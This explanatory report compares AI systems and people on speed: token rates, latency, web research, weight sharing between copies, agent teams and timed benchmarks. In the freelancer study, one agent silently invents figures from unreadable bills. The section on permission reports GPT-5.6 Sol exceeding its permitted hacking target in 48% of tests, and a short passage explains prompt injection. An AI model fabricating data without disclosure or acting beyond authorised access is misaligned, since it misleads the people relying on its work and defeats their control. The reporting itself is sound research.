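Ordinary services running leading models generated about 70 tokens per second for each user in 2026. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives 68.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could generate up to 750 tokens per second in its new Ultrafast mode, 11 times as many as Fable 5, which Anthropic had released by August. That implies about 68 for Fable 5. Er works for the chip maker Cerebras, and the comparison used measurements by Artificial Analysis, a company that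 tests AI services.

Smaller models can run faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a small programming model that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Nine days later, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company was serving it at over 1,200 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The fastest example is the Taalas chip, whose hard-wired model of 8 billion weights reaches 17,000. In October 2026 the cloud company Gimlet announced a service with a target of up to 3,000 tokens per second (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*).

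These rates leave out part of the time a user waits. OpenAI estimates how long a programming task takes by adding four times together:

1. The time to process the prompt and any other material the model receives.
2. The time to generate the output, which is the number of tokens divided by the speed.
3. The time that any tools take, such as a program the model runs to test its code.
4. The delay from sending data over the network.

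Faster generation shortens only the second of these four times. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens, about 225 words, and the other three times add up to half a second. At 68.2 tokens per second, generation takes 4.4 seconds and the total wait is 4.9 seconds. At 1,200 tokens per second, generation takes 0.25 seconds and the total wait is 0.75 seconds. The model generates text almost 18 times as fast, but the user gets the complete reply only 6.5 times as fast.

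In spoken conversation, the delay before a language model starts its answer matters more than how fast it generates the rest. A narrator reading aloud at 160 words a minute speaks about 3.6 tokens a second, so an ordinary service generating 68.2 tokens a second is already about 19 times faster. But a reasoning model may produce 1,000 hidden tokens before it begins its answer. At that speed, this would take 15 seconds, an awkward silence in conversation. At 1,200 tokens a second, it would take only 0.8 seconds.

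While developing Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that the model's speed accounted for only part of the delay in responding. It halved the time before the first token appeared, partly by keeping a connection open between the user's computer and its servers, and cut the overhead of each exchange between the two by 80%. OpenAI published no times in milliseconds, so it is unclear whether the remaining delay is shorter than a pause between two human speakers.

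### Applying the human measure to the models

A token averages about four characters of English, so at one bit per character it carries about four bits. Multiplying a model's tokens per second by four gives its approximate rate in bits per second, the unit that Zheng and Meister use for people. The table shows the calculated rates for several speeds. Nobody has measured the information rates of these models directly.

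| Model or speed | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Multiple of the human 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's limit for chips of 2020 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard speed | 68.2 | 273 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | 750 | 3,000 | 300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 4,800 | 480 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 68,000 | 6,800 |

Using the range for reading instead of the typical human figure would make the ratios three to four and a half times smaller. The ratios probably also overstate the models' information rates. A model's software often picks the next token partly at random, so two equally good answers to one question can differ in most of their words. Zheng and Meister's definition treats variation that doesn't matter to the task as noise, so one would have to subtract it. Much of what these models write is also computer code, which may not carry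 one bit per character.

A more basic problem is that converting to bits adds very little. The calculation assigns one bit per character to both the typist and the model, so the ratio of their information rates is just the ratio of their speeds, 200 characters a second to 10. The table would be the same even if the models wrote nonsense, because it only compares how fast they write with how fast a person types.

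Writing speed is a poor guide to thinking speed, because a model may spend many tokens on a single decision. Suppose a reasoning model generates 2,000 tokens before choosing one of 32 possible chess moves, a choice that carries five bits. At 50 tokens per second, the decision takes 40 seconds, so its rate is an eighth of a bit per second, even though the text streams out at 200 bits per second. A person who considers the same move for three minutes decides at about 0.03 bits per second. The model is then about 4.5 times as fast as the person instead of 20 times, and this ratio would change if either thought for longer. A well-considered move carries no more bits than a careless one, so a low rate does not mean that the thinking was poor.

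Tokens also differ in how much computation they require. A token from GPT-3 requires calculations with 175 billion weights, about 22 times as many as a token from the model on the Taalas chip. In a standard model every token passes through the same layers, so an easy token, such as the second half of a familiar name, takes as long as one that settles the answer to a hard question. Sometimes a single pass does more than is evident from its token, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rhyme ready before it began the line. The brain likewise processes far more information each second than the 10 bits it outputs. All of this affects how quickly a model completes real work, which can only be measured by a timed test of that work.

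### What sets the speed, and what it costs

Larger models are slower because the chip must read more weights for each token and usually compute more layers. In July 2024, the chip maker Groq served two models from the same family. According to Willison, the one with 8 billion weights generated 1,050 tokens per second and the one with 70 billion generated 330. Cerebras started its service in August at 1,800 and 450 tokens per second for models of those sizes. The smaller models were 3.2 and 4 times as fast as the larger ones, close to the factor of 3 that Epoch AI's square-root rule predicts.

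Cerebras reduces the time spent accessing memory by putting 44 gigabytes of memory on one very large chip, next to 900,000 cores. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least four of these chips, but they never have to fetch weights from slower external memory. Two months after that first measurement, Cerebras was serving its 70-billion-weight model at about 2,000 tokens per second. OpenAI was still using the same generation of chip in 2026, so the improvement must have come from better software or from spreading the model over more chips.

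Operators can also raise the speed for each user by processing fewer texts at once, but then fewer customers share the cost of reading the weights. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 at standard speed and $150 in fast mode, which runs about 2.5 times as fast. An hour of continuous output therefore costs about $6 at standard speed and $92 in fast mode. Anthropic has not explained how fast mode works, but smaller batches would raise both speed and price in this way. OpenAI says that ordinary GPUs remain the cheapest way to produce tokens for general use, and that the Cerebras chips are for work where delays matter most.

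Gimlet's service sends each phase of a model's work to the type of chip that suits it best, combining GPUs with Cerebras chips. This makes sense because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which suits a GPU's thousands of cores, but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

Diffusion language models avoid part of that last restriction. Such a model starts with a passage of blank tokens, fills in some of them in one pass, and uses these as context for filling in more. Ten passes might complete the passage, however many tokens it contains. This shortens the chain of dependent steps, which adding chips can't do. When Willison tried Google's DiffusionGemma on NVIDIA's ordinary cloud service in June 2026, it returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second. Google had compared an earlier version with one of its least expensive models, and did not present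 that version as a rival to its best model.

The fastest models have usually been weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software tasks, while the full model scored 77.3%. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Codex-Spark was much quicker, but it drew an orange duck whose body merged with the frame, while the full model drew a recognisable pelican.

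This trade-off became less severe during 2026. In February, OpenAI needed a smaller model to pass 1,000 tokens per second. In August, it was running its full GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750, and Er says that the extra speed doesn't reduce the quality of the answers. OpenAI offered the service only to selected customers at first. Ordinary models were still about eleven times slower, so the speed most people encountered depended on cost and supply as well as on what engineers could achieve.

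A user can also use extra speed to improve quality, because a model that is 15 times faster can make several attempts in the time a slower one needs for one. If Codex-Spark had a 58.4% chance of success on every task, and each attempt were independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 83% of the time, more often than the full model succeeds in one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt is right, which may be easy for a program with good tests but is much harder for a business plan.

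### How much shorter the delays could become

Gwern guesses that a programming task that took 1.5 seconds in 2025 could take about 10 milliseconds if many separate improvements were combined. Besides the faster chips and shorter programs described earlier, he suggests letting a model stop early when an answer is easy, or running several short chains of reasoning at once and keeping the best. After asking its user a question, a model could also plan ahead for the most plausible answers while waiting for the reply, so that its response would seem immediate even though the computation had taken several seconds.

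His most radical proposal is to abandon the layers altogether and train a compact network directly as a mass of logic gates, with connections running in every direction. Engineers would build it into a chip that ran at 100 GHz in a bath of coolant. He compares its speed to that of a virtual-reality headset, which draws a new scene every 10 milliseconds. A program written that quickly could be finished before a message could cross a computer network and return.

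Measured speeds are still far short of this. At 1,500 tokens per second, the rate in Gwern's example, a model can write at most 2,250 tokens in 1.5 seconds. The Taalas chip would produce 170 tokens in 10 milliseconds. To write the same program in that time, its small model would have to run 13 times faster or use a thirteenth of the tokens. A combination of the two seems achievable. A leading model at 750 tokens per second would need a roughly 300-fold improvement, which would take several of Gwern's improvements together. Some of them would probably reduce accuracy, as storing the weights in fewer bits did for Taalas.

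Gwern expects speed to make up for some of that loss. He argues that ten copies of a small, fast model, plus another model to pick the best result, could match a model ten times as large. More generally, he treats speed, precision and intelligence as partial substitutes for one another. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors without any strategy, because the camera detects the opponent's hand forming and the robot responds before the throw is complete. In financial trading, a nanosecond's advantage may be enough to win most of the trades.

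In contests like these, the size of the speed advantage hardly matters once one side can react first. In most intellectual work, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing a patient, a millisecond's delay makes no difference. Gwern accepts that a somewhat more intelligent controller can make up for a great deal of lost speed.

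## Access to the internet and communication between copies

An internet connection can give an AI text to read, tools and services to act through, more computing power, and other systems to communicate with. Anyone with a laptop can read the same text and use most of the same services, so the AI's advantage there comes from reading faster, handling more pages at once, and working without a screen or keyboard.

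People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so a web page of 1,000 words takes a little over four minutes. A language model can process all the tokens of a page at once, so its reading speed depends mainly on how fast its hardware does arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the H100's rating, could therefore process about 7,000 tokens a second and finish the page in a fifth of a second, over a thousand times as fast as a person. In practice the gap is smaller, because chips run below their rated speed and people skim.

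*Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a context window of one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That is enough for about 750 pages of this length, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read.

A program can also request a page or send a command directly, without looking at a display or pressing keys. But many services exist only as pages designed for people, which an AI has to click through as a person would. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of AI search, OpenAI's browser-driving Operator did notably worse than most "deep research" systems, some of which retrieve many sources in parallel. Operating a computer as a person would is also still slow. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives simulated times of about 40 minutes per task for the model of that name and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

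People can rent remote computers but can't use them to enlarge their brains. Bostrom notes, in the list that AI Impacts reprints, that fast cables can add remote capacity to a supercomputer. An AI could run more copies of itself on distant machines, but those machines would do little to speed up a single copy, because chips that share a forward pass have to exchange results many times. A network delay of 100 milliseconds is more than 3,000 times as long as Epoch AI's minimum of 30 microseconds for one such exchange.

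### People and AI at finding things online

OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in 2025, tests whether an AI can find obscure facts on the web. OpenRouter, which runs the test with different search engines, says none of the 1,266 questions can be answered with one search. By 2026 the leading models answered most of them correctly. OpenAI lists scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5.

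These scores are weak evidence about speed, because comparing speed requires times for both the humans and the models. OpenAI's human searchers worked under a time limit in 2025, whereas the 2026 figures are each model's best result at any level of effort.

*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) recorded both. Its 162 questions require evidence from an image, video or other non-text source, often found among conflicting or misleading web pages. Five undergraduates answered a random sample of 50, using ordinary web search and no AI. The table compares them with two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one with the model's built-in search tools and one with added tools for watching videos and examining images. The last row is calculated from the accuracy and the average time.

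| | Students | Gemini with added tools | Gemini with built-in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.4% | 40.1% | 30.9% |
| Correct within five minutes | 59.2% | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| Average time per question | 4.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Searches per question | 2.9 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Pages opened per question | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Correct answers per hour | 10.4 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

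The agent with added tools took as long as the students and opened only slightly more pages, even though it reads far faster. It also chose its sources badly. Its searches turned up about 64 web addresses per question, but only 1.8% of these were among the sources the question writers had used, compared with 38.1% of the students' sources. The students benefited more from extra time than the agents did. Google's Deep Research agent, a separate system, failed to finish about a third of the questions and sometimes searched for 15 minutes without giving an answer.

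But when Wang and colleagues gave Gemini the right sources directly, its accuracy rose only to 47.7%, so poor searching was not the main cause of the errors. Gemini often misread or misinterpreted the evidence. The test also focuses on images and video, which these models handled poorly, and newer models have since appeared. It shows that fast reading doesn't guarantee fast research, but it is poor evidence about text searches.

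People and AI had closer scores on the web puzzles in *DeepDiver* (2025). Five experts averaged 44.0% on 25 questions, using about six searches and nine pages per question. The AI system scored 40.0%, a difference of only one correct answer.

An AI can run many more searches than a person, but more searching doesn't always make its answers more accurate. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research, systems that searched more were more accurate, and a model that averaged fewer than two searches per question did badly. In *SAGE* (2026), however, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched nearly twice as often as GPT-5 on short questions and was much less accurate. Too few searches can ruin an answer, but beyond some point, what the model searches for probably matters more. *SciExplore* found that experts narrow a search with filters and specific names, while AI agents often guess an answer and then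 try to verify it.

### Sharing weights instead of sentences

Copies of a neural network can communicate in a way that people cannot. The AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that thousands of identical copies can study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. It works as follows:

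1. All copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy processes different data and calculates how much it should raise or lower every weight.
3. The copies send one another these changes and average them.
4. Each copy applies the average, so all of them have the same weights again.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model, and one copy would raise it by 0.04 while the other would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. This works because the weight has the same role in both copies. Two people's brains have different neurons and connections, so copying a synapse change from one to the other would not transfer what was learned. A teacher can only produce words and actions for the student to learn from, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

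In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion weights would exchange on the order of a trillion bits, or about one bit per weight. A spoken sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to a Stellar Moments summary of one of his lectures, so one exchange between copies moves about ten billion times as many bits as a sentence. A person listening at 13 bits per second would need about 2,400 years to take in a trillion bits. A link carrying 100 billion bits per second would transmit them in ten seconds, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take about 17 minutes.

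Hinton has also given lower ratios. The lecture summary compares the sentence with a billion bits, a factor of ten million. The abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient" at sharing information. The ratio depends mostly on how many weights the model has.

These ratios count all the bits sent, but most of those bits are not new information. Suppose each copy has read a million tokens of English, which contain about 4 million bits of information at four bits per token. The weight changes follow from the text and the starting weights. The other copies already have the starting weights, so the changes can't give them more new information than the text would. One copy's changes therefore carry as much new information as at most 40,000 sentences, not ten billion. This is still a large advantage, since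 a person would have to listen for about 85 hours to take in as much.

The copies could also send each other the documents, which would take up only a few megabytes, but each copy would then have to process all of them itself. Exchanging weight changes saves that work. People have no equivalent, because a person who receives a textbook still has to study it.

Averaging also weakens what a single copy learns. If only one of 10,000 copies has encountered some fact, averaging reduces that copy's change to one ten-thousandth of its original strength. Developers can partly compensate by making larger changes at each step, but the method is better suited to patterns that many copies find than to a discovery that one copy makes once.

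Hinton says this kind of sharing is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. More precisely, it lets developers finish in months a training run that would take one copy far longer. Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, so copies talking to different customers don't learn from one another in this way. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronised regularly, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the previous hour. Current models can pass on notes and files, but regularly updating shared weights would require them to learn reliably from single experiences, which they still do poorly.

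### Teams that communicate in text

Most AI teams in 2026 consist of agents (language models that work in repeated steps and use tools) that exchange written messages. A model generating 1,200 tokens of text per second conveys roughly 370 times as many bits per second as a person takes in from speech. But each agent has different material in its context window and has to summarise it for the others, which loses some of the information.

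Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when teams are worth this loss, using 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They allowed a single agent more steps than each member of a team, so that the agent and the whole team had the same maximum number of steps. In some teams a lead agent directed the others, in some the agents debated as equals, and in some they worked separately and then combined their results. The table shows how the best and worst types of team did on each task relative to a single agent.

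| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because one can study company filings while others study the news and the firm's operations. In the Minecraft task, however, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall from six blocks, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall in three steps. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary.

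Kim and colleagues found that coordination added 58% to 515% to the work of a single agent, depending on the type of team. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain. They used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models would often exceed that threshold on the same tasks. But their formula for predicting performance explains only a little over a third of the variation, so 45% is a rough guide.

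Some reported gains from teams of AI agents come from doing more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared teams with single agents that used the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require several linked facts, the single agent did as well as the team or better. They argue that passing information through a summary can lose facts but can't add any. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, or when the team uses more computation.

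Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 88.5% as several agents working together, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*. Extra computation may account for much of the improvement. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in groups, notes that Anthropic attributed most of the gain from its own multi-agent research system to the additional tokens.

A team of AI agents can be worthwhile for its speed even if it is no more accurate than a lone agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) measured this on tasks that involve building a whole software project. Teams took 10 minutes to reach 80% of a lone agent's average final score, while the lone agent took 15. The teams' final scores didn't differ clearly from the lone agent's, but the teams cost 1.7 times as much with weaker helpers and 3.8 times as much with helpers as strong as the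 leader. At equal cost, the lone agent did better.

Adding agents gives diminishing returns. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six agents planning routes for robots typically found solutions about twice as fast as one agent. If Amdahl's law explained the whole result, about 60% of the work could be divided among agents, and an unlimited number of agents would be only 2.5 times as fast as one. On a smaller version of the task, three agents found better plans than one agent controlling all the robots, so a team can improve quality when a problem is too large for one agent to handle well.

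A team of agents can be slower than a single agent. *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes this to hidden dependencies between tasks that look separate. Two agents writing different parts of a program may choose incompatible names or formats, whereas a single agent would keep them consistent. Agents can also interfere with one another. *Avalon-M1* describes a project with sixteen parallel agents in which extra agents stopped helping once they all ran into the same bug. Kimi's Agent Swarm can divide a task among up to 300 agents, but that number doesn't measure how much sooner they finish.

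Published speedups can be misleading for a similar reason. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) calculates an idealised speedup for teams doing web research by counting the steps they take in parallel. This figure leaves out slow tools, communication between agents and competition for the same resources, all of which add to wall-clock time.

A large model can also use a team to save money. In *Delegent* (2026), a leading model handed much of the reading to a small, cheap one and answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, as many as it did alone, at 41% of the cost. The saving depends on the difference in price between the models, so a team of identical copies would not get the same saving.

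### Delays, unreliable text and permission

The faster a model is, the more a slow connection holds it back. During a delay of 100 milliseconds, Claude Opus 5 could generate about five tokens at its ordinary speed of 52.8 tokens per second, while a model that runs at 1,200 tokens per second could generate 120. Better engineering can shorten many of these delays, but a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 130 milliseconds, even at the speed of light.

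An AI also has to wait for websites to respond. If 40 pages take a second each to load, an AI that requests them all at once can have them in about a second. But if it has to read each page to find the link to the next, it will wait 40 seconds, however fast it reads. Other steps depend on people or the physical world, so an AI that sends an email in milliseconds may still wait a day for the reply.

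Text found online can also be wrong, and reading it faster doesn't make it more reliable. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes tests of six models with web search over two weeks in February 2026, using questions from BBC News in six languages. The models were more likely to answer wrongly when the question contained a false detail or the retrieved page lacked the necessary facts. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini the correct sources. It answered 43.4% of questions correctly when those sources appeared among ordinary search results and 45.5% when they were the only ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

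An AI that reads web pages and email is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text in the hope that the AI will follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic tests its models for resistance to such attacks. Copying makes the attacks more dangerous because identical copies are likely to have the same weakness, so a page that deceives one may deceive thousands. People are also easy to deceive, but they vary more, so the same trick is less likely to work on all of them.

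An AI's access to the internet also depends on permission. A model by itself only produces text, and its operator's software controls whether a search is run or a message is sent. Website owners can refuse access too. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reports that in 2026 the internet company Cloudflare moved to cut off crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically.

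Limits on what an AI may access only work if the AI respects them or the operator can enforce them. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. A model isolated this way can't use outside services or rent more computers, but its developers can still give it stored text to search, and its copies can still exchange weight changes inside the data centre.

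## Timed tests of people and AI systems on the same work

A timed test gives people and AI systems the same job and records how long each takes. The result includes time spent on mistakes, slow programs and hidden reasoning, which tokens per second doesn't measure. In published results, AI systems range from half of human speed to more than 300 times human speed, mostly because researchers timed different things.

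### Office work, with and without an expert's review

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more occupations than most such tests. It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations. An expert needs an average of 7 hours per task, and a few tasks take weeks.

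Experts compared the models' work with that of another human expert in their occupation, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the graders rated its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the finding that attracted the most attention, that the models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. This counts only the time the model runs and the fees for running it. The paper's appendix lists GPT-5 as 90 times faster. The experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task, which implies about four and a half minutes for GPT-5. The experts' time was worth $361 per task at typical wages, and GPT-5's fees were 474 times lower, or about 76 cents. Elsewhere the paper gives the experts' average as 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which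 would raise the speed ratio to about 127, so the data don't support a figure more precise than "roughly a hundred".

Someone who needs usable work also has to check it, and the graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's output. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5 beat the human expert 39% of the time, so the expert would have to do the job in the other 61% of cases. The average time per task is then:

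4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert keeps asking the model until it produces something good, the average falls to (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. The cost savings also shrink, from a factor of 474 to between 1.18 and 1.63. The table gives the speed ratios for all four models in the appendix.

| Model | Beat the expert | Model time only | One try, then review | Repeated tries and reviews |
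|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the only one that would have slowed the expert down. A model's speed has little effect on the total time once review is included. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the average time with one try would have fallen only from 360 minutes to 355. Even a model that instantly produced perfect work every time would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast, because review would still take 109 minutes, compared with the original 404.

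The calculation probably underrates the models. It counts every output that lost to the expert's as useless, but when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". It also leaves out that experts would get better at writing instructions and spotting errors with practice, and that human work often needs checking too. But it also omits the harm from rare disasters, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the graders put about 3% of GPT-5's failures in that class. GDPval's instructions are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the job required.

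Later models did better work but took longer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT‑5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons, at more than 11 times their speed and less than 1% of their cost. OpenAI doesn't explain why the speed ratio is so much lower than GPT‑5's 90, but it ran GPT‑5.2 at a heavy reasoning setting, so the model probably spent far more time on each task. GPT‑5.2 would still save an expert more time than GPT‑5. With a speed ratio of 11, the same 109 minutes of review and a success rate of 70.9%, Patwardhan and colleagues' formulas give a speedup of about 1.5 with one try and 2.0 with repeated tries.

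In 2026 a conference poster on *GDPval* reported that the top model won or tied roughly 74% of the time. Artificial Analysis has since run a version of the test on newer models, and its *All evaluations* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, nine ahead of the next model. The points are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. They compare the models with one another, so they don't measure how much of an expert's time a model would save.

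### Agents and freelancers

GDPval relies on experts' own reports of how long their work took. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues instead hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded every keystroke and mouse click. Four AI agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source program OpenHands.

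On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, which made them about 8.5 times as fast. The paper's phrase, "88.3% faster", could be misread as meaning less than twice as fast.

The agents also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. Their total time fell by a smaller percentage, so each action must have taken about three times as long as a human one on average. The count somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because an agent can write a whole file in one action, while a person uses one just to type a short phrase. Much of the gap arose because the freelancers worked through programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos.

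The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent could not read the amounts in photographed bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given and searched for different ones online. Two of the three freelancers who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, but every agent designed only for laptops.

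The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. The two versions of OpenHands, the only agents whose costs Wang and colleagues could estimate, cost $0.94 and $2.39. As with GDPval's fees, these figures don't include the cost of anyone's time spent finding the invented numbers.

The freelancers could use AI themselves. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. These estimates are weak because only about a dozen of the 48 freelancers used AI, and the slower group may also have been less skilled. Still, GDPval shows a similar pattern, in which reviewing and redoing the work takes up most of the time that the model saves.

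### Fewer actions, more than faster ones

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, because they can often write a program in one go instead of revising it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. They also write code faster. METR doesn't publish exact times, because these vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software that connects it to its tools.

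Agents have less of an advantage when they have to work through a screen. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that look at screenshots and use a virtual mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a set of short computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds on average. The paper gives a human score of 72.4%, and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives a median human time of roughly two minutes. Astra was more accurate but only about a third faster, even though language models produce text many times faster than people can type. The speed comparison is rough because the human time is a median rather than an average and covers more tasks.

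The gap was wider on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from email, a bank account and a stack of receipts. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Astra averaged 914 seconds (about 15 minutes) at a high reasoning setting, roughly six times as fast. Its score was 75.0%, but that includes partial credit. In XLANG Lab's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Many of Astra's runs probably also failed to complete the whole task. Using OpenAI's simulated time of 40 minutes, which is for a different selection of tasks, would reduce the speed ratio to 2.4.

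Part of the delay comes from the computer, not the model. An agent usually waits two to three seconds after each action for a new screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returned one in less than 30 milliseconds, but agents could take longer overall. In one case, the agent chose "Save As", received a screenshot from before the window had opened, and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later. The models had never trained with such quick responses, so they wasted time on extra checks and waiting.

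More reasoning sometimes saved time. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning, it generated more than two and a half times as many tokens per task, but the average time fell from 492 seconds to 268 and the score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the low setting, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, and needed 56 steps, compared with 32.5 at medium. However, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash took twice as long at medium reasoning on the same tasks and scored no higher.

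### Time horizons measure difficulty

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon, which people often mistake for a measure of speed. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts on each task.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which estimates the agent's chance of success on tasks of each human duration.
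4. The human duration at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's time horizon.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of succeeding at a task that takes people that long. It might have finished such a task in ten minutes. Two agents that succeed equally often have the same time horizon, even if one takes five minutes and the other takes five hours. Running a model on faster chips would not raise its time horizon if it already had enough time to finish.

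The human time serves only to rank the tasks by difficulty, and it seems to do this fairly well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI, although the relationship has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes.

METR counts a task as long only if it is a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people or copies of a model could solve them at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where fixing one problem reveals the next.

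The human times come from people new to the project, like a newly hired contractor. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so an agent's speed advantage over that person would be smaller. By May 2026 the best agents had also become too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

### Why ratios of 8 and 100 can both be correct

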